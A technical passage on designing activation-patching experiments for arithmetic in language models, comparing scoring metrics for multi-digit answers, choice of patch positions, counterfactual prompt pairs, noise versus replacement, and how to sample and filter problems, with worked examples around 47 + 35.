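One-digit additions may also be a special case. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, patched Gemma 2 2B on additions with one to eight digits per operand. The attention heads that mattered for adding two one-digit numbers differed from those that mattered for every larger problem size, and they suspect that the model retrieves the one-digit sums from memory. If so, patching results from 3 + 4 don't show how the model adds 47 and 35.

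### Scoring the first digit that differs

Another option is to find the first position k at which the two answers differ, supply the digits before it, and take the ordinary logit difference there:

$$D_k = z(r_k \mid r_{<k}) - z(r'_k \mid r_{<k})$$

Here r with subscript k is the k-th digit of r, and both answers share the digits before it. For 82 and 85, the experimenter runs the model on "47 + 35 = 8" and "47 + 38 = 8" and compares the logits of "2" and "5". For 82 and 79, the first digits differ, so the experimenter compares the logits of "8" and "7" at "=", without supplying any answer digits.

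The method takes one run of the model per patch, and the supplied digits are correct for both prompts. But it ignores everything after position k. It also measures different digits for different pairs, such as the tens digit for 82 and 79 but the units digit for 82 and 85. Averaging over both kinds of pair mixes the two effects, so it is better to group the pairs by k and draw a separate map for each group.

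### Summing over the whole answer

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log probability that the model writes a whole sequence of digits a is

$$S(a) = \sum_{t} \ln P(a_t \mid \text{prompt},\, a_{<t})$$

The natural replacement for the logit difference is S(r) − S(r'), and the effect of a patch is the change in this score. If both answers are single tokens, the score equals the logit difference. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, uses a normalised form of the score to avoid reducing a number to its first token.

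Take "37 + 35 =" as the counterfactual prompt, with r' = 72, and suppose that after some patch the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.3. After either digit it gives "2" a probability of 0.9. Then

$$P(82) = 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54, \qquad P(72) = 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$$

and the log ratio is ln(0.54/0.27) = ln 2, or about 0.69. All of it comes from the first digit. The second digit contributes ln(0.9/0.9), which is zero. For 82 against 85 it would be the other way round, because the terms for "8" cancel and only the units digits remain. The sum therefore picks out the differing digit automatically, and it includes any later digits too.

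Scoring a complete answer takes only one run, however long the answer is, because the model makes a prediction at every position of an input such as "47 + 35 = 82" in the same run. Each patch needs two runs, one for r and one for r'.

The quantity also means the same thing for every tokeniser. This let Li and Subramani (2026) use one metric for two-digit addition in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of whether circuits are consistent across examples. They summed the log probabilities of the right answer's tokens but did not subtract the sum for r', so their score lacks the cancellation that makes the logit difference useful.

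When answers differ in length, one may be the beginning of another. A model that writes "105" has also written "10", so "10" can never have a lower probability than "105". To score 10 as a complete answer, the experimenter has to include the token that ends the number, such as a line break.

### Averaging the digits

Sun and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities of the correct digits over all answer positions. In the example above, 82 scores (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. The average is easy to read and always lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't the probability of any particular output. The table compares it with other scores for three hypothetical patched outputs, with r = 82 and r' = 72.

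| Digit probabilities after the patch | P(82) | Log ratio of 82 to 72, first digit only | Log ratio, whole answer | Mean digit probability of 82 | Answer when the model always picks the likeliest digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" 0.6, then "2" 0.9; "7" 0.3, then "2" 0.9 | 0.54 | +0.69 | +0.69 | 0.75 | 82 |
| "8" 0.6, then "2" 0.3 and "5" 0.6; "7" 0.3, then "2" 0.9 | 0.18 | +0.69 | −0.41 | 0.45 | 85 |
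| "8" 0.1, then "2" 0.9; "7" 0.8, then "2" 0.9 | 0.09 | −2.08 | −2.08 | 0.50 | 72 |

The first-digit score can't distinguish the first two rows, although the model gets the sum right in one and wrong in the other. The mean ranks the third row above the second, even though the model is only half as likely to write 82 in the third, because a high probability on the second digit offsets a very low one on the first.

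The longer the answer, the more the mean probability of its correct digits understates the effect of breaking one digit. If a patch reduces the probability of one correct digit in an eight-digit answer from 1 to 0, the mean falls by only 0.125, but the model can no longer get the sum right.

Combining the digits into one score makes it harder to compare problems of different sizes, which was the purpose of the experiment. The score for a one-digit answer reflects a single prediction, while the score for an eight-digit answer combines eight. Two maps could therefore differ even if the model computed each digit in the same way. Separate maps for each digit position would show whether the computation itself differs.

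### What supplying the earlier digits changes

Computing either the sum or the average involves feeding the model the correct earlier digits, even when it would have written different ones, which is called teacher forcing. In the third row of the table, 0.9 is the probability that the model writes "2" after "8", but it would write "8" itself only one time in ten.

The supplied digits also give the model information. In 47 + 35, the tens digits sum to 7, so an "8" in the answer shows that the units column carried. A patch may have removed that information from the "=" position, yet the model can recover it from the supplied "8". The result from *Reason to Rote* is an extreme case, because supplying the correct first token was enough to correct the rest. Patching a component that all the digits depend on could therefore affect the first digit and barely change the others.

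Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, set out two versions of the KL divergence that treat the earlier digits differently. Both work in the disrupting direction. Let P₀ be the probabilities on the original prompt without a patch and P* the probabilities with one. Next-token patching supplies the correct digits and adds up the divergences:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid r_{<t}) \,\|\, P^*(\cdot \mid r_{<t})\big)$$

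Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of entire answers. For two tokens this comes to

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(a_1) \,\|\, P^*(a_1)\big) + \sum_{a_1} P_0(a_1)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid a_1) \,\|\, P^*(\cdot \mid a_1)\big)$$

so the second term is an average over every first token that the unpatched model might write, weighted by its probability. Sun describes next-token patching as a test of local, step-by-step effects and joint-token patching as a test of whether the answer holds together as a whole.

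Next-token patching is exact and takes little compute, but the compute needed for joint-token patching grows quickly with the length of the answer. A two-digit answer has ten possible first digits, while an eight-digit answer has ten million possible sets of the first seven, so in practice the experimenter has to sample. If the unpatched model gives the correct first digit, "8", a probability of 0.98, that beginning has nearly all the weight and the two methods will usually give similar results. The results can differ more on sums that are harder for the model. Sun used next-token patching for Gemma 2 2B, on operands of one to eight digits.

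Both versions take the earlier digits from the correct answer or from the unpatched model, so neither shows what the patched model does after its own mistakes. If a patch makes the model begin with "7", we have to let it continue generating to see whether it answers 72, 79 or something else.

### Generating the whole answer

The most direct test is to let the patched model generate its answer and check whether it is exactly 82. This takes one generation step per digit, and the patch has to remain in effect throughout. If the code reprocesses the prompt without the patch to generate the second digit, that digit comes from an unpatched model.

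An exact match is a clear success, and a failure can show which digits the patch restored. An answer of 85, for example, means that the patch restored the tens digit but not the units digit. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used a strict version of this test when it patched between problems with opposite carries. Swapping the carry should have changed one particular digit and left the rest alone, and any other change counted as a failure. In 64 pairs, patching never produced the complete expected answer. A looser score, such as a drop in the probability of the old answer, could have made the same patches look partly successful.

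Like other all-or-nothing scores, exact match misses partial effects, and the problem gets worse as answers get longer. If each digit independently has an 80% chance of being right, a two-digit answer matches 64% of the time and an eight-digit answer only 17%. Both studies by Sun therefore use exact match to measure how well the unpatched model adds and a graded score to measure the effects of patching.

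The matching rule can affect which answers count as correct. Mueller and colleagues tested models that tokenize numbers digit by digit, generating as many tokens as the correct answer has digits. This rule would accept 82 from a model that would have gone on to write 820. Li and Subramani define accuracy by comparing the model's most likely token with the target answer token. Applied literally to Gemma 2, that definition would count 85 as a correct answer to 47 + 35.

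### Which positions to patch

Given "47 + 35 = 8", the model predicts the "8" at the "=" position and the "2" one position later. A patch to an MLP at "=" can change the "2" only if attention heads in later layers carry its effect to that next position. A map that covers only the prompt may therefore show the components that produce the tens digit but omit those that produce the units digit, because they act at the "8" position, which is outside the map.

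Some studies still patch only the prompt. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) ran 13 models on a version of each prompt with the sign flipped and replaced activations only at the last prompt token. If a model writes one digit at a time, this patch directly affects only the first digit. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* patched only the image and the parts of the prompt that had changed, but scored the whole answer. Patching only the input is useful for studying how information leaves it, but less suitable for finding where the model computes each digit.

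An experimenter who also patches the answer positions has to choose which answer digits the model reads when the activations are saved. In the earlier example, the counterfactual prompt is "21 + 58 =", with r' = 79. To score 82, the experimenter runs the model on "21 + 58 = 8" and inserts an activation saved at the "8" in "47 + 35 = 8". The tokens at the two positions match, but the counterfactual prompt now contains the beginning of a wrong answer. To score 79, the experimenter has to run the model on "21 + 58 = 7". An activation saved at the "8" would then bring the digit 8 with it, and a residual-stream patch before the first layer would only change the 7 to an 8. Saving a second set of activations from "47 + 35 = 7" fixes the mismatch but puts a wrong digit into the original prompt.

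Pairs whose answers share a first digit avoid this problem, so they are the best ones for studying the second token, even though they are useless for a first-token score. For example, 47 + 35 is 82 and 47 + 38 is 85, so the "8" is correct in both "47 + 35 = 8" and "47 + 38 = 8". The experimenter can then patch any position, including the "8", and score the units digit.

Researchers can also avoid choosing positions. Sun and colleagues swapped each attention head's entire activation, and Li and Subramani added up each component's estimated effects over all positions. These scores cover the components that produce later digits, but they don't show which digit a component helps produce.

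### Leaving digit-token models out

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by dropping the affected models. Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits on several tasks, but left Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B out of the arithmetic part because their tokenizers split numbers into digits. Their other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, have single tokens for the answers, but GPT-2 Small can't add. The arithmetic comparison therefore uses only Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the comparison on sentences like the one about John and Mary uses all four models. A ranking of methods based on one model could easily reflect something peculiar to that model.

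Excluding Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 2B wasn't strictly necessary, since the summed log probability would have worked as a metric for all the models. Qwen 2.5 0.5B was a poor candidate anyway, because it got only 37% of additions and 29% of subtractions right. But Gemma 2 2B gets most additions right, so it would have provided thousands of correctly answered sums.

Findings from models that use one token per number may not apply to the digit-token models that researchers leave out. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that the two kinds of model learn fundamentally different tasks. A model with a token for 82 must finish the sum in a single pass, while a digit-token model needs only the next digit and can leave the rest for later. The argument is plausible, but a digit-token model still has to do some of the units work before it writes the tens digit, because the "8" of 82 depends on whether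 7 + 5 is more than 9.

The existing comparisons don't settle the question. In LLaMA 7B, Stolfo and colleagues attributed 36.1% of the total MLP effect to the later MLPs at the last token, close to the 40.2% in GPT-J and the 43.2% in Pythia 2.8B, another open model. This similarity doesn't show that the pattern carries over to answers of several tokens, where the models should differ, because the experiment limited LLaMA to one-digit results, which it too completed in a single pass.

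Mueller and colleagues included Gemma 2 2B in their search for an internal carry signal. They counted an intervention as successful if the model gave the predicted answer. The best success rates were 65% for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma 2 2B, which they describe as chance level. They think the difference is probably due to tokenisation, but it could equally be because the Llama model has about three times as many parameters or because it is much better at addition. A convincing test would need two models that differ only in their tokenisers.

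## Changing the operands

An experimenter who replaces "47 + 35 =" with another addition can change one operand, both operands, or both while keeping the sum at 82. This choice determines which information differs between the two runs, and therefore what a high value in the patching map can mean. In the table, the model runs on a counterfactual prompt with one activation patched in from "47 + 35 =". The last three columns give the expected answer if that activation carries only one piece of information.

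| Counterfactual prompt | Answer without a patch | Patch carries only 47 | Patch carries only 35 | Patch carries only the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 58 (both operands changed) | 79 | 105 | 56 | 82 |
| 41 + 35 (one operand changed) | 76 | 82 | 76 | 82 |
| 29 + 53 (same result) | 82 | 100 | 64 | 82 |

Changing 47 + 35 to 21 + 58 changes both operands, the total, both of its digits, and whether the units column carries. A large patching effect could reflect any of these differences, though the logits of 105 (47 + 58) and 56 (21 + 35) can help to separate them.

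When the clean prompt is 47 + 35 and the counterfactual is 41 + 35, the runs initially differ at only one token. Restoring the clean residual stream at that token before the first layer fully recovers the answer 82. A high cell at the position of 35 shows that information about 47 has moved there. But a high cell at "=" doesn't show whether the patch carries the operand or the sum, because with 35 fixed, each determines the other and either one leads to the same answer.

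With 29 + 53, a component that carries only the sum has the same output in both runs, so patching it does nothing. A component that carries an operand should push the model away from 82. A cell that is high for 21 + 58 and dark for 29 + 53 is therefore a candidate for carrying the result. (This pair also has matching column sums, since 7 + 5 and 9 + 3 are both 12. With 41 + 41 the total would match but the columns would not.)

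### Changing both operands

Stolfo and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J and repeated their experiments on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. They used six templates for each of the four operators, such as "47 + 35 =" and "What is the sum of 47 and 35?". For each template and operator they drew 50 pairs of prompts, or 20 for LLaMA and Goat, for a total of 1,200 pairs for GPT-J. Operands and results went up to 300, except for LLaMA, where results were single digits. To improve accuracy, they put two solved problems with the same operator before each question, and GPT-J then got 67.8% right overall.

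Patching had a large effect at four places in GPT-J: the first-layer MLPs at each of the two operands and, at the last token, the attention layers from 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. The effect at the operands was expected, because a first-layer MLP processes little besides the token at its own position, so patching it comes close to swapping the operand. The effect of the late MLPs peaked at layers 19 and 20 for all four operators. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that attention carries the operands to the last token, where the MLPs compute the result.

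Attention seems to play a similar part in a much larger model. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) patched the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B on pairs of word problems with the same wording but different numbers. When they overwrote the residual stream just before the answer, the normalised effect jumped from 0.12 at layer 39 to 0.48 at layer 40. Patching only the attention output had an effect of 0.32 at layer 40 and none immediately afterwards, while patching the MLPs had an effect only in later layers. However, they scored the log probability of the correct answer to the unpatched problem, which falls both when a patch brings in the new numbers and when it only disrupts the calculation.

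Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, used a stricter score when patching between different three-digit additions in Llama 3 8B, counting a patch as successful only if the model gave the exact answer to the other sum. Overwriting the residual stream at the last token never achieved this up to layer 16 and always did from layer 17 on. Overwriting all the other positions had the opposite effect. So from layer 17, the last position holds everything that distinguishes one sum from another. The experiment can't show whether that position holds the finished total or two operands that later layers have yet to add, because the model would give the same answer in either case.

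### The same-result test

To separate operands from results, Stolfo and colleagues repeated their experiment on pairs with equal answers, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. They summarised each map by the late MLPs' share of the total effect, which they call relative importance:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\sum_{\text{late MLPs at the last token}} \ln(R+1)}{\sum_{\text{all MLPs}} \ln(R+1)}$$

R is an MLP's score on the ratio metric, and "late" means from the middle layer onwards. In GPT-J, the late MLPs' share fell from 40.2% to 4.4% when the operands changed but the result stayed the same.

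| Model and prompts | Accuracy | RI, different results | RI, same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 81.3% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 0.9% | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 39.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% |

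The prompt "How much is 47 plus 35? A:" has about six tokens from the first operand onwards, and GPT-J has 28 layers. If all the MLPs at those tokens contributed equally, the late-layer MLPs at the last token would account for about 9% of the total effect.

The three-operand rows fit the general pattern less well. Pythia could hardly solve these problems until Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned it, and the late MLPs stood out only after fine-tuning, which links them to getting the answer right. But the share with the result fixed also doubled, to 13.6%. One possible reason is that a three-operand problem has an intermediate value, such as the ratio in "the difference between 90 and the ratio between 40 and 5", and this value can change even when the final answer doesn't.

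Two controls on GPT-J tested whether late MLPs matter for answers in general or only for arithmetic. In the first, the model had to retrieve a number from questions such as "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?". The late MLPs' share of the effect was 8.7%, although the answer was again a number. Their share was 4.2% on factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, where most of the effect was in early layers at the subject of the question.

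A finer comparison used single neurons in layer 19 and numbers up to 20. Of the 400 neurons with the largest effects on arithmetic in numerals, half were also among the top 400 for arithmetic in words. The overlap with number retrieval was 22% to 23%. With factual questions it was 9% to 10%, which is what two random rankings would give. These controls are good evidence that the late MLPs do something specific to arithmetic, but the same-result test is needed to tell whether it involves the operands or the result.

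### How the ratio metric behaves when the answers match

The ratio metric compares two answers, r and r', and on a same-result pair these are one token. The paper gives the formula in a single form. Applied unchanged, with x standing for the probability of 82 after the patch divided by its probability before, it becomes

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x + \frac{1}{x} - 2\right)$$

When both prompts have the answer 82, the score is (x + 1/x)/2 − 1, where x is the probability of 82 after patching divided by its probability before. The score can't be negative, and doubling the probability gives the same score as halving it. It is also nearly flat around x = 1, so small changes score close to zero. Cutting the probability by a fifth scores 0.025, halving it scores 0.25, and cutting it to a tenth scores 4.05. The logit difference can't be used here because it subtracts the logit of 82 from itself and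 is always zero.

Stolfo and colleagues dealt with this cancellation in their logarithmic score, which equals the change in logit difference when the results differ. When the results are equal, they replace it with the absolute change in ln P(r), as described in their appendix. The relative-importance figures, however, use the ratio metric.

The starting probabilities differ as well. The tiny probability of 82 on "21 + 58 =" magnifies weak effects, but a model given "29 + 53 =" may already assign 82 a probability of 0.9, and lowering it slightly changes the score little. Suppose a patch shifts the logit of 82 by 0.8. An upward shift from a probability of 0.001 multiplies the probability by 2.2 and scores 0.61. A downward shift from 0.9 lowers the probability to 0.80 and scores 0.007, about ninety times less.

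Same-result pairs shrink the scores of weak effects much more than those of strong ones, so the shrinkage doesn't cancel when relative importance is calculated as a share within each experiment. It would cancel if every score shrank by the same factor. In a hypothetical model, only sixteen MLPs matter. Two early ones, at the operands, each shift the logit of 82 by 6, and fourteen late ones, at the last token, each shift it by 0.8. The shifts are equally large in both experiments, upwards when the results differ and downwards when the results match.

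| | Different results | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| P(82) before patching | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| ln(R + 1) for each early MLP | 4.97 | 3.03 |
| ln(R + 1) for each late MLP | 0.48 | 0.007 |
| Relative importance of the late MLPs | 40% | 1.5% |

The late MLPs' share falls sharply even though they affect the logit of 82 exactly as much as before. If the model started less confident, giving 82 a probability of 0.5, their share would be 14%. GPT-J's real starting probabilities must have varied a lot from sum to sum, so we can't use these figures to work out how much of the reported fall is an artefact, but they show that a fall from 40.2% to 4.4% could occur without any change in the information the late MLPs carry. Switching to the absolute change in ln P would solve only part of the problem, because a logit shift of 0.8 changes ln P by 0.80 in one experiment and by 0.12 in the other.

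Two other findings from Stolfo and colleagues are more convincing. First, the late MLPs had their largest effects at layers 19 and 20 when the two prompts had different results, but at layers 14 to 18 when the results were equal. Compression alone shouldn't cause this shift, because it preserves the ranking of the layers on any one pair, though averaging over pairs could disturb the ranking somewhat. Second, attention had its largest effect at layer 13 in both experiments, as one would expect if attention carries operands.

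The other result, from an appendix, is a count of how often patches on same-result pairs changed GPT-J's top answer, so it doesn't depend on the ratio metric. Patches to the MLPs of layers 14 to 17 were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, while patches at layers 19 and 20 were the most likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. If GPT-J gets 29 + 53 wrong and 47 + 35 right, an MLP output from the second prompt that contains the total, 82, can correct the mistake, but one that contains only 47 or 35 would push the model towards 100 or 64.

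The conclusion that layers 19 and 20 carry information about the result therefore looks sound, but the 4.4% doesn't measure how little information they carry about the operands. The information about the result also may not be the exact total, since a component that represented only that the answer was in the low eighties would look the same on this test.

### Scoring an answer that neither prompt has

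A same-result experiment becomes much more sensitive if it measures the logits of the answers that a transplanted operand would produce. For 29 + 53 patched from 47 + 35, these answers are 100 (47 + 53) and 64 (29 + 35). The logit of 100 minus the logit of 82 isn't fixed at zero, and it rises if the patch brings in 47 but not if the patch lowers every number's logit equally.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) used this design on two-step problems in Qwen2.5-7B, where the answer depends on a sub-answer. For example, one problem might have b = 3 + 2 and a = 1 + b, so a is 6. Its partner might have b = 3 + 1 and a = 2 + b, so a is also 6. If an activation from the partner carries its sub-answer, 4, into the first problem, the model should answer 1 + 4 = 5. Neither problem has that answer, so general damage is very unlikely to produce it.

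Merin patched the whole residual stream after every layer. Patching the token of the operand that differed made the model give the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs. Patching all five positions between the end of the sub-answer's equation and the token just before the answer did so in only 0.2% to 0.3%, even though they were patched together. So the model was not passing the sub-answer along by itself through those positions.

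The model might already have finished the whole calculation by then, but an equal-answer pair could not show this, because replacing one 6 with another would not change the output. Merin therefore ran a second version in which the problems differed in a single operand and had different answers. Patching the same five positions now produced the partner's answer in about 8% of pairs, mostly from the "=" near the end. Merin treats this result as unresolved because it is clearly above zero but below the 10% threshold set in advance. It also has the same weakness as the 41 + 35 example, since transferring the operand, the sub-answer or the final answer would lead to the same output. It is worth running both versions, because equal-answer pairs can reveal operands but not a finished answer, while one-operand pairs can reveal either but can't distinguish between them.

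### Changing one operand

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, changed one operand at a time in prompts to GPT-NeoX-20B. They ran prompts like "Please calculate 78 + 62 =" and patched in the disrupting direction, replacing one attention layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on "78 + 93". They tracked the probabilities of the original answer, 140, and the counterfactual answer, 171, separately. They attribute the transfer of information from the prompt to attention layers 12 to 19.

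They tested the operands individually because of a result from earlier in the study, when they had converted the residual stream at the last token into a predicted word after each attention layer. The first operand was the top prediction at some layer in 49% of additions and the second in 45%, but in 64% of cases only one of the two appeared. They suspected that the missing operand was present in a less explicit form. Converting to words can only find a number stored in the form that the output layer reads. Patching doesn't have this restriction, so separate patching maps for each operand are a natural way to check.

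These patches alone can't distinguish 93 from 171, for the reason given earlier. The interpretation rests partly on the order of the layers. In the converted predictions, the right answer began to appear around layer 26 for small sums and layers 35 to 40 for larger ones, well after layers 12 to 19. This makes it more likely that the attention layers were carrying operands, though a model could hold a total in a form that the conversion misses.

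*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a simpler task, in which a model names the larger of two numbers. Suppose the original pair is 80 and 50, and the counterfactual replaces 80 with 20, so that the right answer becomes 50. In experiments of this kind, inserting an activation from the original run into the counterfactual run made the model answer 20, rather than the 80 we might expect. The patch had carried over which position held the larger number, not the number itself.

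The study compares the logit of 20 with that of 50. Scoring 80 would have counted any patch that reinserted the old number as a success. The study also tests both orders of the numbers, in case a component is biased towards one position. Position matters less to the answer, but here too the logits to compare should be chosen after working out what each hypothesis predicts.

### Adding noise to the operands

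An experimenter can add random noise to the token embeddings of 47 and 35 instead of replacing the two numbers with others. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches in GPT-J, using Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.

For addition and subtraction, replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did, but for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result. These comparisons used probability and logit difference, so the ratio metric's small denominator doesn't explain the differences. On factual prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise gave peaks two to five times higher than replacement. Zhang and Nanda conclude that the effect of the method is hard to predict, so an experimenter can't correct a noise-based map by scaling it.

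Replacing an operand and adding noise to it also remove different information. When 21 replaces 47, the prompt is still a well-formed sum with a two-digit number in that position. Strong noise can remove even the information that the token was a number, so a high-scoring cell may come from a component that recognises numbers in general. Noise also provides no counterfactual answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to take r' from the matching replacement prompt to calculate a logit difference. The same-result test can't be run with noise, because noise can't hold the result fixed.

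Noise may also disrupt the mechanism under study. In the sentences about John and Mary, the three heads that copy the right name normally give it 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, this fell to 26%, and the other name received 21%. They then restored a group of earlier heads that direct the copying, which recovered the full original logit difference with replacement but only about half of it with noise. They recommend replacement whenever suitable tokens exist, which is nearly always the case for arithmetic.

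### Which numbers to draw

The tokeniser sets an upper limit on operands and answers. Within that limit, the way experimenters sample the numbers affects what kind of arithmetic they study. Stolfo and colleagues required products of at most 300, which leaves 1,767 ordered pairs of factors, about a third of which include a 1. If an experimenter samples these pairs uniformly, the model can answer about one multiplication in three by copying an operand. Division is similar, since a third of the eligible problems divide by 1 or divide a number by itself. This might help explain why GPT-J did better on multiplication (82.8%) than on addition (69.3%). Zhang and Nanda's range for multiplication, 1 to 23, reduces the problem, since only 9% of its pairs include a 1.

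Changing the operands while keeping the result fixed requires enough operand pairs that give the same result. There are 81 ways to write 82 as an ordered sum of two positive whole numbers, but only four ways to write it as a product, and two of those include a 1. The problem is worse with the single-digit results used for LLaMA. For example, the only sums that give 3 are 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, so the "different" operands are the same two numbers in reverse order. A component that encoded which numbers were present but not their order would appear to encode the result. LLaMA's fall from 36.1% to 7.5% is therefore weaker evidence than GPT-J's fall.

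The distance between the two answers also affects what a patching map shows. If both prompts are drawn uniformly from all additions with sums up to 300, their answers differ by about 80 on average, and only about 5% of pairs have answers within 5 of each other. Maps from such a sample mostly show how the model distinguishes large answers from small ones. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3 8B that responds to subtraction results between 150 and 180. It would be active for both 226 − 68 = 158 and 226 − 58 = 168, so swapping its activation between those prompts would have little effect. With a distant counterfactual such as 226 − 188 = 38, the same neuron would stand out on the map.

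Patching finds components that set the rough size of the answer when the pairs are distant, and components that determine the exact number when they are close. Both can be useful, but averaging over all distances mixes them. The pairs can easily be sorted by distance, with a separate map for each group. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* sets a minimum gap between its numbers, which is sensible for a comparison task because a model might confuse 50 with 51.

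Finally, corresponding tokens in the two prompts have to line up. In a model that tokenizes each digit separately, 9 + 73 can't be a same-result partner for 47 + 35, because 9 is one token and 47 is two. This leaves 63 of the 81 ways to make 82. Word problems need more care, since a longer number anywhere in the question shifts every token after it. Qu and Gomes used only pairs of equal length.

### Keeping only the sums that the model gets right

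If the model gets 47 + 35 wrong, its stored activations may not contain 82, and restoring them can't recover the right answer. If it gets the counterfactual wrong, r' isn't the answer the patch has to displace. Most studies therefore discard such prompts. Yan and Merin both used pairs in which the model answered each problem correctly, as did Qu and Gomes.

Keeping only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly excludes few pairs if the model is accurate. Llama 3 8B got about 99% of Yan's additions right. A weaker model loses many more pairs. GPT-J's accuracy was 69.3% on addition and 40.8% on division, so if errors are independent, only 48% of addition pairs and 17% of division pairs would remain. Requirements other than correctness can exclude even more. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, a pair was eligible only if both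 written solutions were complete and had a clear point at which to patch, and only 15 of 128 pairs qualified.

The surviving pairs also over-represent easy sums. GPT-NeoX-20B got 97% of additions right when operands and results stayed below 100, but 79% when they ranged up to 520. If half the pairs consist of small sums and half of large ones, about 60% of the pairs left after filtering will be small. This can move the peaks in a map, because Baeumel and colleagues found that the answer emerges several layers earlier for small sums. If two models are compared using a separate filter for each, the weaker model's map will come from easier sums, so part of any difference between the maps may be due to the sums rather than the models.

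Keeping prompts that the model answers wrongly causes a different problem. Stolfo and colleagues appear to have kept them, since they counted patches that turned wrong answers into right ones. The peak's height varied between operators, which they linked to how well GPT-J could do each operation. A lower peak for division may therefore reflect the many divisions that GPT-J couldn't do, and is weak evidence of how it handles the ones it could. But their evidence about layers 19 and 20 depends on the prompts that a filter would have removed.

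Experimenters can make one patching map from the pairs the model answers correctly and another from the rest, and report how many pairs went into each. To compare operators or models, they can also match the retained problems by the size of their numbers, or use only the problems that every model gets right.

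## Changing the operator, the operation or the worked examples

When only the operands differ, both runs perform the same operation, so the map can't show where the model represents whether to add or subtract. To find that, an experimenter can change "47 + 35 =" to "47 − 35 =". The original answer r is still 82, and r' is 12.

### Swapping the operator

Stolfo and colleagues made this kind of swap in GPT-J. One prompt might ask for the sum of 11 and 7 and the other for their product. The map of effects looked much like the one for operands. Effects were strong in early MLPs at tokens inside the question, and in the middle attention layers and later MLPs at the last token. Those later MLPs accounted for 31.4% of the total MLP effect, compared with 40.2% when the operands changed. They conclude that attention carries the operator to the last token much as it carries the operands.

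The paper's main text places the early effect at the operator tokens, but an appendix places it at the operand tokens. In the first layer, the effect can occur only at the operator tokens, because GPT-J's first MLP reads only the token at its own position. At the operands 11 and 7, it therefore produces the same vector in both runs, and patching it has no effect.

A strong effect at "=" is ambiguous, as it was when one operand changed. If the patch carries only the plus sign, the model works out 47 + 35 and answers 82, and if it carries the finished sum, the model also answers 82. Fixing the result is no help, because two operators almost never agree on the same operands. (With positive whole numbers, the only exceptions are 2 + 2 and 2 × 2, 4 − 2 and 4 ÷ 2, and multiplying or dividing by 1.) But an experimenter can change the first operand along with the operator. Since 117 − 35 is also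 82, each kind of information then leads to a different answer:

| What the patch carries from "47 + 35 =" | Answer when patched into "47 − 35 =" | Answer when patched into "117 − 35 =" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the operator | 82 | 152 |
| Only 47 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the sum | 82 | 82 |

The swap also changes the size of the answer. Adding b instead of subtracting it raises the result by 2b, which is 70 here and averages about 79 for random two-digit numbers. A component that signals only that the answer is large could therefore be mistaken for one that represents the operator. A small second operand reduces the problem, since 47 + 3 and 47 − 3 differ by only 6.

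Swapping plus and minus never changes whether the answer is odd or even, because a + b and a − b differ by 2b, which is even. If b is a multiple of 5, such as 35, the last digit also stays the same. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to the remainder when a number is divided by a small number such as 2. The swap would miss any of these neurons that track whether the result is even.

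Keeping the operands fixed also restricts the choice of problems. For GPT-J, answers had to lie between 1 and 300. There are 44,850 subtractions with operands and results in that range, but only 875 of them still have a result in range when the minus sign is replaced by a multiplication sign, and about a third of those subtract 1. The drop from 40.2% to 31.4% may partly reflect this change in the mix of problems. The two solved problems before each question may also have contributed. If they matched the question's operation in the operator pairs too, they changed along with the operator. Patching the question's operator token would then have left two examples that still showed the other operation and worked against the patch.

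*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) makes a finer change within a single prompt, exchanging individual dimensions of the vectors for two operators in the same expression. The two answers of interest come from different orders of calculation. For "2 + 3 * 4 =", for example, multiplying first gives 14 and working from left to right gives 20. Because the numbers stay in place, the experimenter can look for the dimensions that push the model from one order to the other.

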